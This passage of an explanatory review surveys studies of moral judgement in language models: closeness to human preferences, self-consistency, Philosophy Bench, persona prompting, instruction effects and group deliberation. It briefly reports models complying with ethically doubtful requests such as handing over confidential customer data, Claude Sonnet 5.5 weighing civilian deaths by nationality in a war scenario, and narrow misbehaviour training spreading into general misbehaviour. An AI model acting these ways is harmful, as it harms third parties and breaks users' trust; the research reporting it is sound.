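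To measure overall closeness, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated the straight-line distance between each model's nine preferences and people's, as Arbel did with ratings of the hidden fee. The median distance for commercial models was 0.9, the same as if a model differed from people by 0.3 on each of the nine features. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), but updates did not reliably bring models closer. Two models can be equally far from people in opposite directions, so similar distances don't imply a shared profile.

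Some of the variation may come from the question format. Every model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and Oh and Demberg found that changing those labels shifts models' choices. But all 52 models got the same format, so the labels can explain differences between models only if the models respond to them differently.

### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model could differ from other models and still have a stable profile of its own. In October 2024, Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a method from economics to test 39 models for such a profile. He asked how far each model agreed with five statements, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for the good of society. Each model first answered freely once, then went through 160 rounds in which it had to pick one set of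 five answers from a list of 100 such sets.

The lists overlapped, so the choices could contradict each other. Roughly, a model that picks A over B and B over C should not pick C over A. If its choices never form such a loop, one fixed ranking of answers can explain them all. Seror scored how close each model's choices came to fitting a single ranking and compared the score with those of 1,000 simulated models that picked at random from the same lists.

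Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of the random choosers, and two more beat at least 90%. Seror emphasises that every company in the study had at least one model among the seven. But he could not distinguish the remaining 30 models from random choosers even at the looser threshold. About two models in 39 would pass the stricter test by luck, and one of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model in which settled moral principles would be surprising.

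A model could have principles and still fail the test, since comparing 100 rows of numbers is hard and some models chose "Option 1" every time. Seror also found what he calls a shared core among the seven. When he mixed samples of their choices, any pair fitted a common ranking between 24% and 48% of the time. But their estimated ideal answers were mostly near the middle of the scale, so part of what they share may be a tendency to give neutral answers.

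### Differences among the models of 2026

More recent models also differ. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 scenarios in which a user wants something ethically doubtful. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and in another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three models voted on whether each response leaned towards duties or outcomes.

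Claude models leaned furthest towards duty. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a duty, and Claude stood out most on honesty, tending to refuse a task rather than deceive anyone. Grok 4.2 leaned furthest towards outcomes and carried out requests that the others refused. The GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes (12.8%) but mostly avoided moral language and followed the user's wishes.

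These results reflect models' willingness to comply with users as well as their moral judgements. A model that hands over customer data because a user told it to is being obedient, not necessarily weighing outcomes, so "consequentialist" may overstate what Grok is doing. The voters also came from three of the four model families tested, which could have affected the scoring, but a gap as wide as the one between Claude and Grok is hard to attribute to that.

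An informal test from November 2026 suggests that models from one company can also differ. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) told models that they led a country at war and could save 1,000 of their own civilians only by a strike that would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi usually struck, whatever the victims' nationality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the victims were American, 13 when French and 27 when Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5.

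Both forms of the sui generis hypothesis therefore find some support. The exaggerated preference for saving the larger group and the reversal on fitness look like departures from human judgement that the models share, while the preferences about pedestrians and nationality look specific to individual models. Almeida and colleagues' distinction needs one refinement, because a departure peculiar to one model need not reflect a deliberate choice by its company. Anthropic presumably did not intend Sonnet and Opus to differ over whose civilians may die. The difference must have come from something in the training of each version, perhaps something nobody noticed.

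The variation also makes it risky to say that language models in general judge like lay people or like experts. Testing only Claude 3 Opus on the driving dilemmas would have led to a different conclusion from testing only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though each conclusion would have been correct for the model tested.

### Asking GPT-4o to judge like a judge

If a model has a fixed profile, telling it to answer as somebody else should change its tone more than its verdicts. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent much as law students did when deciding the war-crimes appeal in their study. They then tried six ways of making it decide the appeal as federal judges had.

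The researchers first asked the model to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, although the share of real judges who upheld it had ranged from 40% to 100% across the four versions. They then told the model that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. This brought its rulings slightly closer to the judges' (an average gap of 18 percentage points instead of 21), but only because it stopped responding to the precedent. The defendant's likeability still made no significant difference, and the model mentioned his good deeds in its written reasons only to dismiss them.

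The most revealing attempt used a classic article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion to survive. GPT-4o read the article and predicted that, if the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction, two of the judges would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o to decide the case itself using each judge's philosophy, and it upheld the conviction every time. When told to decide as a legal realist, it cited the realities of modern warfare and the need for accountability to defend the result that the precedent already supported.

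When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a subject in a social science experiment, nothing important changed. When they told it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it followed precedent more closely and also responded to whether the defendant was sympathetic. They regard this as the only prompt that made its response to sympathy more like a judge's. But by their own description, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

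### Duty, outcomes and balance

Other models change their answers more when instructed to. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave three OpenAI models 41 moral dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing some people to save more, and collected 65,575 answers. One instruction was to treat human dignity as an absolute limit and not count lives, another was to save as many lives as possible, and a third was to balance dignity against other concerns. The table shows how often GPT-4 and o3-mini chose the sacrifice, and how often GPT-3.5 would not decide.

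| Instruction | GPT-4 sacrificed | o3-mini sacrificed | GPT-3.5 declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% | 24% |
| Dignity is absolute | 70% | 13% | 69% |
| Balance dignity and lives | 89% | 73% | 80% |
| Save the most lives | 87% | 82% | 5% |

People chose the sacrifice about 52% of the time on average, though much of that figure comes from visitors to a website of joke trolley problems. GPT-4's answers hardly changed with the instructions. In the standard trolley case, it diverted the trolley under every instruction, including the one not to weigh lives. o3-mini followed that instruction so closely that its answers ended up much further from people's than before, but the instruction to balance barely changed its answers.

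GPT-4 almost always approved of cutting up a healthy patient to give her organs to five others, whatever instructions it was given, although it never chose to push the man off the footbridge when told that dignity was absolute. The transplant result is suspect because Engel and colleagues had added a final sentence to some of the dilemmas to make them comparable, such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." GPT-4 may have answered that sentence instead of the story about the surgeon.

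How far an instruction moves a model seems to depend on the model. On Philosophy Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most when told to favour duties or outcomes. Across all the families, telling models to think about duty had a stronger effect than telling them to think about outcomes. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models for a Christian organisation and found that their ethics scores changed significantly when the question included "according to Christianity". But adding that phrase turns the question into one about Christian views, so the different scores may not show a change in the models' own judgements.

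### Many voices

Much of this makes sense if a model learns during pretraining to imitate the many kinds of people whose writing it reads, and post-training or the prompt then selects and refines one of these characters. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, call this theory the persona selection model and trace it to Andreas (2022), Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and Marks and colleagues (2026).

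If the theory is right, whether a model judges like a lay person or an expert is a question about its default persona, the character it plays when nobody has asked for another. The same model could judge passably as either a juror or an ethicist. A company could change the default from one to the other without teaching the model anything new about morals, which would help to explain why updates sometimes change a model's judgements abruptly. The question would still matter, because most users get the default.

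The main evidence for the theory is that narrow training can have broad effects. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave in general, as if it had taken on a bad character. Del Pinal and colleagues looked for the reverse. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, only to be helpful, and it gave unsafe replies to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then wrote four constitutions, based on duty, outcomes, virtue and obedience to humans. For each constitution, they had a larger model revise replies to harmful requests to fit it, and trained the small model on the revised replies.

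Some versions were trained on only one kind of harmful request, such as requests for help with harassment. They also became much safer on other kinds, with even the worst of them giving harmful replies about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. This improvement could mean that every constitution had brought out the same generally decent assistant. To check, the researchers asked each version whether it would endorse 360 statements, including one about a duty to follow moral rules regardless of the consequences. Training on the duty-based replies made the model agree more with statements about duty and less with utilitarian ones. Training on the outcome-based replies did the opposite, even when all the harmful requests had been about harassment or crime.

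The other two constitutions gave less clear results. The original model already agreed with most statements about virtue, so there was little room for agreement to rise, and the broadly trained version of the obedient model hedged too much to classify easily. The revised replies may also have kept some of each constitution's vocabulary, and a model that learned the word "duty" from them might endorse statements containing it without judging cases as a follower of Kant would.

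That worry is realistic, because the values models endorse can be a poor guide to their verdicts. MINT Research Lab describes research from 2024 in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered each of two moral questionnaires about as consistently as people do. But the values they endorsed on one explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete acts on the other, compared with 17% to 38% in people. The lab also describes a study by Samway and colleagues (2025) in which models answering trolley problems appealed more to duties while reasoning towards a verdict and more to consequences when explaining it afterwards.

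GPT-4o's performance as a judge fits the theory poorly. The model could say what a realist judge would decide, which suggests that the character was available to it, but it did not reach that verdict when asked to play such a judge. One possible defence is that OpenAI's post-training fixed the model's default too firmly for a prompt to change. Another is that the training text never contained the right voice, since judges leave sympathy out of their written opinions.

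### Models in company

A model's judgements can change even without a new role. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree.

When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after a group discussion. Overall, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.594). For Gemma 3 the factor was about 5, while GPT-4.1's ratings changed reliably only in groups of three. Discussion made no significant difference to ratings in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

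People in groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person to save many. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes this to groups paying more attention to consequences. They conclude that the cause varies between models, with GPT-4.1 becoming more willing to break a rule when the benefit is large and Llama 3.3 sometimes becoming more favourable even to actions with the worse outcome. The evidence for these separate explanations is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself, because several of the effects were only just significant among many comparisons.

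Every participant in these discussions was the same model, but the shift in ratings does not necessarily show that the model has no settled view. A group writes far more than a lone model before giving its final rating, so the shift may come from longer deliberation rather than from discussion with other copies. A single copy that argued with itself for six rounds might shift just as much.

### What would show that a pattern persists

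People are not perfectly steady either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) compares the problem with a long dispute in psychology about whether character explains much of what people do. In some experiments, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, although critics question both the experiments and what they imply about character. Lay people are still taken to have typical judgements, so a model's profile should only have to be about as stable as a person's.

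Some models may not have a stable profile at all. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports on four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial edits but changed when the story was told from another point of view. When the researchers asked for a verdict in three different ways, a model gave the same one all three times for only 35.7% of the scenarios. People may also be kinder to someone who tells her own story, so the 37.9% figure needs a human comparison before it counts against the models.

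Other findings suggest that how consistently a model answers is a stable trait, whichever character it plays. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models fill in a moral questionnaire as a series of different characters. Changing the character moved all the models' answers by broadly similar amounts, with the most changeable model only 1.6 times as changeable as the least. How consistently a model answered while playing one character varied more than tenfold between models, and almost all of that variation depended on the model's family.

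Fitoussi also found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured the United States whichever country it led. In otherwise identical scenarios, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs when leading the United States, but never struck the United States in 12 runs when leading China. A good imitation of a Chinese leader would hardly be so protective of American civilians at the expense of Chinese ones. Twelve runs per side of one scenario is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be chance.

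A proper test would look at effects and not at single answers. For each role r, a researcher could calculate

E<sub>r</sub> = (average answer to version A in role r) − (average answer to version B in role r)

Suppose a model with no assigned role rates the blame for a harmful outcome at 6 and for a harmless one at 4, and when playing a forgiving grandmother it gives 4 and 2. The role makes its ratings milder, but E, the difference between the two ratings, is 2 both times, so the outcome affects its ratings as much as before. If E kept its sign and rough size across many roles, the pattern would probably belong to the model rather than to a particular role.

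Assigning a model a role is informative when real people in that role would not show the pattern being tested. A model that favours the letter of the law when playing a lawyer may just be playing the part well. If it does so just as strongly when playing a judge known for bending rules, as GPT-4o did, the role can't be the source. Researchers should also give the same instructions to some lay people and experts, because a juror told to think like a judge will change some of her answers too, and nobody has measured how many.
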